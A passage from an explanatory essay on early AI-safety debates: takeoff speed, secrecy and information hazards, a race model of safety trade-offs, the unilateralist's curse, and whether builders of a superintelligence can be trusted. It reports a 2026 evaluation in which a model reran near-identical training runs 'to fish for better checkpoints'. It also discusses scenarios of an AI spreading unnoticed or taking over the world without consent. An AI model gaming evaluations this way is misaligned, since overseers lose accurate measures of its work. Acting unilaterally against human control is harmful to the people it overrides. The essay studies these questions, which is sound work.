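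Somebody might still find a method that needs far less computing power. Yudkowsky had stopped basing forecasts on computer hardware because he thought the amount needed "depended on how smart you were". If there is a design that needs a thousandth of the computing power, a small group might find it. But the large companies are looking too, and they could run it on a thousand times as many machines.

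The field is also crowded. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. This fits Hanson's picture of many rivals better than the idea of one project far ahead of the rest, though the number of models is weak evidence of how far the best one leads the second. Close competition has its own dangers, because rivals may skimp on safety to finish first, as in the race model that Shulman later worked on.

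A single laboratory can still jump ahead for a while. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos Preview, takes its title from the apparent size of the jump. The author favored the explanation that the model was simply larger than its predecessors, in which case progress might soon slow down again. The author also suspected that Anthropic's own benchmarks exaggerated the jump. If size was the cause, other rich companies could buy the same lead.

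The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view is that AI systems now help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on this, and a Reuters report on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, summarizes the main results. In August the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and AI worked alongside people on more than 90% of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

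AI can now work on its own design, so in Yudkowsky's terms the meta level is no longer well protected. Hanson had argued that tools which improve tools seldom give one team a big advantage. To apply that argument here, he would have to show that 30,000 artificial researchers are just another such tool. But this work is happening inside a large company, and several of its rivals have agents of their own. The evidence supports Yudkowsky's view of what an AI can do to its own design, but it doesn't settle whether one project will end up far ahead.

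Whether one small project could outrun the rest of the world depends a good deal on how much faster research goes as the AI improves, which partly determines the exponent *p*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of a researcher there. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

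Progress speeds up less than output per researcher does, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It says another group's model probably put the figure at around eight. Anthropic's estimate implies that the loop was still weak in 2026, whereas Redwood's implies that a doubling was not very far off.

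There is also some direct evidence on Hanson's question of whether an AI would know which changes to make. Models have become good at repeating other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

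Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to devise a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a technique human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

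This is close to what Hanson predicted, because the models could make plenty of changes but were poor at identifying which ones would help. Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, did not fully match the published result. But it had learned a good part of the method without anybody meaning to share it. This suggests a kind of leak that neither man discussed in 2008, through which any laboratory that trains on public text may absorb its rivals' published ideas.

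The result covers only one technique, and it may not hold for long. Owen and Bye themselves called recent progress "exceptionally fast". A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic has described a scenario, summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, in which AI systems no longer need human help to improve themselves and only the supply of computing power limits the pace. Yudkowsky would then have been right about self-improvement, but the advantage would go to whoever owned the most computers rather than to a small private team.

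## Would secrecy have made disaster less likely?

The Singularity Institute had a reason for secrecy even if it had no chance of building an AGI first. If it published a discovery about how to build one, careless builders could use it as easily as careful ones, and nobody could take it back.

This reason for secrecy is strongest if making an AI safe is harder than making it powerful. Suppose it takes ten years of research to build a powerful AI and fifteen to build one that reliably does what its designers intended. If everybody shares everything, there will be five years in which people can build only the dangerous kind. A group that keeps its work on making AI powerful private does not bring that period closer. If the group is far enough ahead, it may even learn how to make a powerful AI safe before anyone else can build a powerful one.

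### Differential equations before algebra

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, once said the Institute's task was to "discover differential equations before anyone else has discovered algebra", according to a comment on *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, a 2010 LessWrong post about a new approach to AI. Algebra stands for knowing how to make an AI clever enough to be dangerous, and differential equations for knowing how to make one that predictably follows the rules its designers give it. The commenter warned that publishing the new approach, if it worked, would add to the public knowledge of algebra.

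Another reader called the task absurd, because nobody can do differential equations without algebra. The reply was that the Institute only had to work out differential equations before anyone "who isn't concerned with friendliness" had discovered algebra. The careful group would therefore have to discover algebra itself and keep it secret until it had worked out differential equations.

The comparison is second-hand, but people at the Institute did think along these lines. In the 2013 strategy conversation that MIRI published, Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He contrasted this with autopilot software, which engineers design very differently because they need guarantees about how it will behave.

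Dai argued in 2013 that a team would have to get most of the way to an AGI before it could start on many of the safety problems, which would then take a long time to solve. During that time, the team would be holding a nearly complete recipe for a dangerous AI. The harder the safety work, the more valuable the secret would become and the longer the team would have to keep it. If the chance of a leak were 10% a year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be about 65%.

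A defender of the Institute's plan agreed with Dai about the order of events, but replied that researchers could start on some other safety problems right away. Dai answered that MIRI was not working on those. It was studying decision theory (how an agent should choose) and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved), and he thought progress on both would bring AGI closer. He would have preferred work on consciousness, ethics and the methods of philosophy, which as far as he could tell would not have that effect.

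### What the Institute held back

After the Institute published its 2011 strategic plan, a critic on LessWrong complained that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said in a talk that most of what people need to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI. The critic argued that, if so, ordinary AI researchers should be able to recognise the Institute's good work, but they had not. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had spent several years mostly on blogs and a book, and was also "reluctant to release work that he thinks is relevant to building AGI".

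If most of the theory of Friendly AI is also theory of AGI, this reluctance leaves very little to publish. It also means outsiders cannot tell whether a breakthrough has been kept secret or has not happened. One participant in the 2010 discussion guessed that the Institute had not made enough progress "to have anything worth keeping secret". This is plausible because, by Shulman's account, Yudkowsky had done most of the technical work, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff.

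Some of the Institute's admirers wanted stricter rules than the Institute had. One suggested that AGI researchers should stop publishing and join the Institute or a similar group, which would share its insights with them only after a long probation and a promise to stay for life. Another thought that even a 0.1% chance of a hard takeoff was reason enough not to discuss publicly how to build an AI, and quoted an argument that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. That argument is about how much reducing the risk would be worth, but people disagreed about whether secrecy would reduce it.

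The Institute did publish some technical work. The philosopher David Chalmers reportedly considered its decision theory a major advance, and was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to explain it to academics. By October 2013 Paul Christiano had given a talk at Harvard on probabilistic logic, developed from a MIRI workshop, and was writing a journal article about it. This resembled the kind of work that Dai thought would bring AGI closer.

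### Which information is dangerous?

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave people better terms for arguing about this. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Three of his many types bear on AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The source code of a seed AI would be another example.
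- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable developer may need nothing more, and sometimes just seeing that a thing is possible is enough of a hint.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known ideas is the powerful one.

A team that keeps its code private but describes its approach or shows off its results has dealt with only the first of these. The Institute's own warnings were also a problem, because telling people that superintelligence might give its owner control of the world would almost inevitably make it more attractive to those who wanted such control.

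Bostrom also described several ways secrecy can fail. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Secrets may also leak faster as a lead grows, because it may not be feasible to hide more than about one generation of technology beyond what the other side has. In that case, rushing ahead does not lengthen the lead and only gives everyone the dangerous technology sooner. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that insiders defend secrecy partly because access to secrets gives them status, and that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger even in purely military terms.

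Bostrom mentioned the option of doing less of the dangerous research, though he did not recommend a general policy. The arguments about the Institute give this option little attention. A group that does no AGI work has no results to keep secret, but the Institute could not take this option while it intended to build the AI.

### The price of a secret

The most practical objection to secrecy was that the team's results could be stolen. Dai thought information security greatly favoured the attacker, so the team would have to spend far more on protecting its results than others spent on stealing them. The plan's defender pointed to the Manhattan Project and the secret projects of the US National Security Agency, where security had mostly worked. But these projects had a government's resources, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, so a charity would probably have done no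 better.

The defender also suggested that a single donor could discreetly pay for a team. Dai agreed this was probably the best way to avoid theft, but he doubted the team could attract enough talent. It would also need somebody other than Yudkowsky, because most AGI researchers had already heard of him.

Recruiting was already hard for the Institute without secrecy. Shulman counted 21 past or future Nobel laureates on the Manhattan Project and was not confident that the Institute could assemble a comparable share of the world's talent in its field. Dai pointed out that open discussions of decision theory on LessWrong had created a pool of interested people, some of whom became the Institute's research associates. This is only one example, but it suggests that the Institute found collaborators by showing people its work.

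Donors had a similar problem. One LessWrong commenter imagined a potential donor asking how the work was going, hearing that it was all secret, and backing away. Shulman answered a related complaint by saying that the Institute could report more fully on its finances, activities and strategy. Donors would then know how the Institute spent their money, but not whether the research was any good.

Secrecy also means that fewer people look for mistakes, even if the team arranges some outside checking. One commenter who favoured secrecy was "conflicted" about this. Like Hibbard, the commenter thought that catching dangerous bugs took many qualified reviewers, but also worried that if word got out that a powerful AI was nearly finished, governments might interfere and reckless groups might steal it. The commenter decided that secrecy was "the safer choice, and should be the default", but did not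 estimate either risk. Someone who thought bugs were more likely than theft could accept the same points and favour openness.

Dai thought that merely gathering between ten and fifty world-class people to work on Friendly AI would probably spur competition and speed up AGI. Hiding the results would do little to prevent this, because competitors would still notice the hiring. The team would have to hide its own existence, which it could not do while asking the public for donations.

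Another critic compared the approach to "security through obscurity", the much-criticised practice of protecting a computer system by hiding how it works. The critic preferred to discuss AI openly on LessWrong, where people could keep safety a central concern. A supporter of secrecy replied that the comparison only works when a tested public method is available, and that nobody had one for building a safe AGI. This is a good reply to the comparison, but it doesn't answer the critic's other point, that a group which stops talking to the rest of the field loses its influence over it.

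Most of these objections show that secrecy is burdensome and unreliable, but not that publishing is harmless. A secret that leaks after five years has still given the team five years to work on safety. Whether that time justifies the burdens of secrecy depends on how much safety work the team does and how close other people already were to the same discovery.

### A model of the race

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a mathematical model of an AI arms race in 2011. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, presented one, with a result they found surprising: teams that know more about one another's abilities may take more risks. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model uses these quantities:

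- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
- *s* is its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- *e* is the enmity between teams. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.
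- *μ* measures how much capability matters. If *μ* is small, the teams are close together and cutting corners can easily decide the race. If it is large, skill usually decides it.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. They calculated it for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's.

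Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and suppose that one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5.

If nobody knows anything, both teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which here is 0.5.

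If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and the weaker one 0.25. Weak teams take more risks because they have less chance of winning safely.

If everybody knows everything, the stronger team sets its safety according to its lead, Δ, choosing *s* = Δ/*e*, which here is 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.1. With this much enmity, the weaker team would prefer a nearly 10% chance of success to letting its rival win.

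The stronger team wins in all three conditions, but with different risks:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk over all races with *n* = 2, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 0.3 | 70% | 67% |

With *μ* = 2 and the same enmity, the average risk is 0% under total ignorance, and 33% and 42% under the other two conditions. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risks are 0%, 56% and 42%, in the same order. Total ignorance is never worse than the other two conditions and is usually much safer.

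This supports secrecy less than it seems to, because in the safest condition the teams don't know their own capability either. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the actual situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. But a team can't stay in that condition by keeping its results private, because it still knows them itself. Hiding them from the other teams only moves the race from the third condition towards the second. That lowers the risk from 42% to 33% in one of the examples above, raises it from 42% to 56% in another, and makes no difference on average in the first example.

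This is because when capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if another is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy where either is high. They added in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which matters because lower enmity reduces the risk in all three conditions. Having fewer teams also reduces the risk in most cases, which is why they favoured mergers. With five teams instead of two, the first risk in the table would rise from 50% to 80%.

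The result has very little bearing on publishing safety research. The information in the model is about how capable each team is, and a paper on how to give an AI safe goals need not reveal that. If the paper also lets builders be safer without slowing down, it weakens the trade-off between safety and speed that makes the race dangerous. The result is more relevant to a laboratory that announces how powerful its latest system is.

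Publishing a method for building more powerful AI changes the capabilities themselves. If the weaker team in the example used the stronger one's published work to raise its capability from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's safety would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 and the risk of disaster would rise from 70% to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues did not work through this case, but it follows from their equations. It is probably the best argument for withholding capability research that can be drawn from the model.

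The model is also very simple. The teams choose their safety once and know exactly how much risk they are taking. Later work gives a more mixed picture:

- *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance over time. There, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. Shulman and Armstrong had raised a related problem in 2011: AI research needs no rare materials, so checking that everyone is keeping an agreement would take very intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers.
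- *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds. As the title indicates, players who fell behind took more risks. This is some reason to hide who is winning, if one can.
- *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to an effect in the other direction. Racing is likely to make developers more secretive, and the public then finds it harder to debate the risks.

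### The unilateralist's curse

The race model assumes that teams take risks because they want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that remains even if everyone wants only what is best for the world.

Suppose that ten groups have independently made the same discovery, that publishing it would be harmful, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The secret gets out if even one group makes that mistake, so the most optimistic group effectively decides for all of them. With *N* groups and a probability *p* of error for each, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Here it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

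The figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If they all read the same blogs and trust the same experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release will be closer to 10%. This mattered in 2013 because the AI safety field was small.

The curse is a good argument against being the only one to publish. A researcher who wants to release something that everyone else who knows it has kept secret should ask why they did. The curse also limits what one group can achieve by keeping quiet. If ten groups have the result, the Institute's silence does little good unless the other nine are silent too.

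But the curse applies equally to a closed team that relies on its own judgement of its own AI, because that team is also acting unilaterally. If ten well-meaning teams are each deciding whether to switch on an AI, rather than whether to publish a discovery, there is the same 65% chance that at least one will run an unsafe design. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he was unconvinced his work could reasonably have negative consequences on balance. Dai replied, "Every AGI researcher is unconvinced by that, about their own work."

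The builder's best answer is that somebody else will build the AI anyway, so holding back would only replace a risky AI with a worse one. This may be true, but it is an estimate, and the team that most overestimates its rivals will be the most eager to start.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the published version of the paper, added the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

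The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something good. If a safety method worked only when ten laboratories each released their part of it, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly holding back, there would again be a 65% chance of failure. The curse is therefore a reason not to let any one member decide for the group, which doesn't always favour caution.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can demand stronger evidence before acting. In the paper's example, where the value of an action and the errors in judging it both follow a standard normal distribution, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but if two people could act, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and if four could, an estimate of 1. They can also let the group decide. In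 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the next February.

A secret AI project can't easily consult others about a discovery without revealing it, and it may not know who else has made the same one. A vote among the laboratories would also leave out everyone who had thought AI too dangerous to work on. Bostrom and colleagues made the general point that some people lack the ability to act only because they had already decided that acting would be a mistake.

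The main objection to the principle comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that a good deal of progress has come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. They gave the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They answered that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from some extra unilateral action. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their concession about mavericks.

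The historical record is also a poor guide to this decision. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Australia survived that mistake, but nobody can learn from people who acted alone in the past how often a lone group would be right about a superintelligence, or what would be left if it were wrong.

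## Could a small group be trusted with that much power?

If a team kept its discoveries secret and built the first superintelligence, it might end up with more power than any government. People who objected to this had three separate worries:

- Ego: the builders may overrate themselves and go ahead with a design that does not work.
- Motive: they may use the AI to serve themselves.
- Legitimacy: they may have no right to decide for everybody else, even if they are wise and kind.

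### Who should go first?

In March 1999, before the Singularity Institute existed, members of the Extropians list argued about which mind should be the first to become a "Power", their word for a being far more intelligent than any human. The first Power might be an AI or an upload, a person turned into the kind of emulation Hanson later wrote about.

A member who signed as den Otter thought that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become a Power himself. He considered any other Power an unacceptable threat because no human could predict what it would do. Yudkowsky replied that if only one person could win, everyone would sabotage everyone else. He said den Otter's chance of winning started at one in six billion and could not possibly exceed one in a hundred. He argued that even a completely selfish person would do better to help build an AI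 if its chance of turning out friendly was higher than that.

Another member, Michael Lorrey, asked den Otter whom he trusted. "No-one of course," he answered. Lorrey had suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and making them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people, and that candidates could bribe the investigators. He also thought that even the most benevolent person might become murderous after gaining so much power. If he was right, no test would help much, because it can only examine people before they gain that power.

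His own solution was for a small group to pool its money and become Powers at the same moment, so that nobody had to let anyone else go first. This might protect the members from one another, but it offers no protection to people outside the group.

Yudkowsky said he would not trust any mind with his interests unless he could see its source code. He believed he understood what would motivate Elisson, his planned seed AI, and would trust it more than himself. If somebody had to upload a human first, he expected a large organisation to choose an altruist such as Lee Daniel Crocker, another member of the list. Crocker answered, in a message that Lorrey quoted, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them." He said he was altruistic because he needed other people's cooperation, and he thought that would probably change if he stopped needing it. Lorrey then proposed built-in restrictions on the first uploads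 until there were perhaps 10,000 of them to keep each other in check.

Yudkowsky's case for the AI depended on the idea that selfishness is a product of evolution, so an AI written from scratch need not be selfish. *Creating Friendly AI* later devoted a section to this idea. The idea is plausible, but it deals only with the AI's motives. The programmers could still make mistakes, and source code reassures only people who understand what it will do.

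This matters more now that companies train AI systems instead of writing out their motives by hand. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a later debate among several of the same Extropians. Yudkowsky argued there that nobody can inspect how large language models work, and that a superintelligence built this way would inevitably lead to human extinction. By his 1999 standard, nobody should trust such a system over a person.

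Den Otter and Yudkowsky were still arguing in March 2000. By then Yudkowsky was describing a "Sysop", short for system operator, an AI that would run the world as an operating system runs a computer. It would give everyone the same services and as much freedom as possible. He put the chance of success at between 10% and 70%, with a middle figure of 30% he had "pulled out of the air". Den Otter accepted the range but said these were bad odds for something with no second chance. He would rather face a thousand equals than one vastly superior being, and wanted several independent Powers as a safeguard against human programming errors.

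Yudkowsky saw no advantage in a group of minds over a single well-designed one. That may be true if the single mind works as intended, but den Otter worried about what would happen if it didn't. His safeguard of having several Powers also has a weakness, because Powers built to the same faulty design would probably fail in the same way.

### Enlightened despots

The Sysop came up again in August 2001, in a thread called "Sysops and enlightened despots". Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, argued that even a despot with excellent motives would rule badly, because no ruler can know what everybody wants. Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's founders, replied and quoted Sandberg at length.

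Sandberg thought an AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the whole of society, and grow more complex whenever anything else did. People would have to either limit their own growth or live inside a system that used most of its resources to monitor itself. He preferred a messier world in which disasters happen and people develop defences against them. He also objected to presenting the Sysop as the only realistic alternative to global death, because this cut off discussion of other options.

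Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. The Sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its care, and it might place copies of itself wherever society spread. A Friendly AI would set up a Sysop only if it judged that best, and could abandon the arrangement later. Atkins said he was eager to hear a better idea but was not convinced that a messy future would be safer.

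This is a reasonable answer to the problem of information, but the comparison with a constitution raises the problem of consent. The American states ratified the Constitution through elected conventions, and later generations have amended it. Nobody would have elected the Sysop, and only the Sysop could decide to end its rule. Sandberg wrote the following month that he did not support philosopher kings, human or posthuman, who used force to bring about their ideas. He had also written in 1999 that sharing power among many enlightened despots reduces the risks but never removes them.

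Atkins said the Institute had removed almost every mention of the Sysop from its website months earlier and now preferred the term "Transition Guide". The new name sounded less like a ruler, but the guide, like the Sysop, would not have been appointed by anyone.

Yudkowsky (2000) had already tried to rule out selfish builders. *The Singularitarian Principles* set out what he thought supporters of the singularity had in common. Under the principle of Globalism, nobody who wanted a "personal, private Singularity" counted as a Singularitarian. A supporter could believe that the first group to build an AI would control the universe, but only if they were willing to let another supporter build it. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave everybody else behind, though the only penalty was that they no longer counted as Singularitarians.

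Globalism is about motive, and the other principles do little to establish legitimacy. Under the principle of Independence, no human institution had authority over a Singularitarian unless that person voluntarily accepted it. If all the others died, the last Singularitarian would carry on alone. The principle of Nonsuppression barred supporters from stopping one another's technologies, partly because human-level minds "cannot [afford] to trust themselves" to navigate the future without safeguards. Yudkowsky used this as a reason not to ban a technology, but it seems at least as good a reason not to launch a superintelligence on one's own authority.

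### Hibbard's case for public control

*Creating Friendly AI* argued that there was little need to worry about who would be in charge, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. In his May 2003 critique, Hibbard objected that corporations and governments would make the decisions, not researchers. They would own the five-billion-dollar computers that ran the most powerful AIs, and would give those AIs values that served profit or military power. He thought only a strong public movement, working through government regulation, could make these owners protect everyone's interests. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left terms such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.

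Yudkowsky answered that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values could give it values that represented the whole species. He found it hard to believe that such a person would use that knowledge for anything as "small and mean" as profit or conquest. He thought anyone who understood less would lose control of the AI and get nothing they wanted.

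This argument treats skill as a guarantee of good motives, which is a lot to assume, since brilliant people have often worked for armies and shareholders. Hibbard replied that some organisations would have military or commercial motives, and that an AI built to win wars might kill a great many people.

He returned to the subject on 26 May, writing that it was "hard to imagine a safe singularity created in secret". He reasoned that a machine with good values, whether his own kind or the Institute's, would act openly. But a well-meaning AI might hide for a while to avoid a panic, and in *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky had imagined one spreading its machines across the world unnoticed. Even so, outsiders could not tell a secret project with good intentions from one with bad intentions, which is a reason to distrust both.

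Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Three days later, Hibbard drafted one for any machine that learned and could perform more than a set number of operations per second. He guessed 10¹⁵ for the threshold. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only value, and would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

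Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build these machines, and powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Under the looser version, private teams could apply for licences, but government inspectors would work among them and the teams would have to prove that their designs complied. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his proposals.

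Yudkowsky replied that there is "no divine right of democracy". He thought that elected politicians could not understand how little they knew, and that having the voters' support made them think they were infallible. This is a serious objection because Hibbard's rule would have made one theory of safe AI compulsory. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If he was right, the design would have been unsafe even if a majority in Congress had approved it.

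However, the licences and inspectors could have worked without the happiness rule. Hibbard's second argument did not depend on politicians being clever. He thought that anyone who respected people enough to want a safe singularity for them should also get their consent. Legislators' ignorance does not give a private group the right to decide in their place.

### Taking the builders out of the goal

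A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for builders to create a superintelligence without imposing their own wishes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and makes the decision to ask for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

The AI would make the same kind of estimate for the whole of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they:

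- knew more
- thought faster
- were more like the people they wished to be
- had spent longer growing up together

It would then look for wishes that most people shared. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The whole system could be replaced with something else if that was what humanity was estimated to want.

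In this scheme, the builders' wishes count no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote. To test the idea, he imagined al-Qaeda members who were building a superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. They would never agree to write in his values, and he would never agree to write in theirs. But each side could advise the other to include everyone in the world and to allow for the possibility that its present beliefs were mistaken. He concluded that he should follow this advice himself. He repeated in a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, that builders must not write in ideas they happen to like, such as libertarianism or socialism.

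He also said that builders who disliked the predicted result could abandon the AI before setting it irrevocably in motion, but could not adjust the outcome. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. A "Last Judge", chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the builders could try another definition of humanity's wishes, with about three attempts in all. Choosing among *n* options gives log₂ *n* bits of influence, so three attempts give the builders 1.6 bits and sixteen would give them four. The number of bits doesn't measure how different the options are, so even one bit could decide whether humanity survives.

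Yudkowsky would not write in a bill of rights either, because if he listed ten rights he expected to get at least three wrong. He accepted that a selfish majority might therefore vote to leave a minority out. He told people who found this alarming that the only alternative was for the programmers to take over the world.

This design answers the worry about selfish builders better than a promise to be good, because somebody could inspect it and see whether it favoured its makers. But a closed team wouldn't let outsiders look, so they would have to take its word that it had used the design.

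The proposal also leaves the builders with a great deal to decide. They would have to define "knew more" and "thought faster" precisely enough for a machine, and different definitions might lead to different futures. Yudkowsky said so himself: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the new theory was an improvement because it no longer relied on the undefined terms, but he made these objections:

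- The AI would need some values to guide its learning before it had worked out what humanity wanted, and the theory did not supply them.
- People's wishes might not agree. The AI would then stop, and nothing would prevent somebody else from building a different one.
- Yudkowsky advised people not to fight over the politics of AI design. This seemed to leave the Institute's being first as the only path to a friendly AI, which was hard to imagine against Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense.
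- If the Institute did get there first, the US government would simply take over the project.

As an example of the last of these, Hibbard cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised the work. This is only one case, and Hibbard noted that the government later largely gave up trying to suppress encryption research. But if a government did seize the AI, its builders' good character would no longer protect anyone.

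In May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute intended to build an AI first and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked how anyone would enforce its design without a government.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests the reply that humanity, not the Institute, would be in charge afterwards. But nobody outside the team would have agreed to switch the AI on. Until humanity took charge, the AI would be acting on its own prediction of what people would say, without asking them, even if a very accurate prediction might give them what they want.

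Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described the proposal as a plan for a very advanced AI, to be used only "if you're extremely confident" that you can give the AI complicated goals. A less confident team would need a simpler goal, and the builders would again have to choose one for everybody.

### Does admitting a mistake show better judgement?

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a serious misjudgement of his own. In late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done if anybody had built them. He thought it would be vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world. But he also refused to use his lack of working code as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write it.

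He had known that he might be making a fundamental mistake, and had worked out careful arguments for going ahead anyway, but he had no real sense that he could fail. He thought other AI researchers had the same problem. They could easily imagine a rival beating them, but not their own error killing six billion people. He resolved not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe", and to say openly that he was not ready to write code, even though this would lower his status among people who built AI.

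One reader asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had affected his confidence in his current thinking. He answered that it is easy to express confidence and just as easy to pretend to have doubts, so people should look at what he did. His mistakes had made him set higher standards for an AI design, kept him from writing code, and led him to prepare for somebody else to take over.

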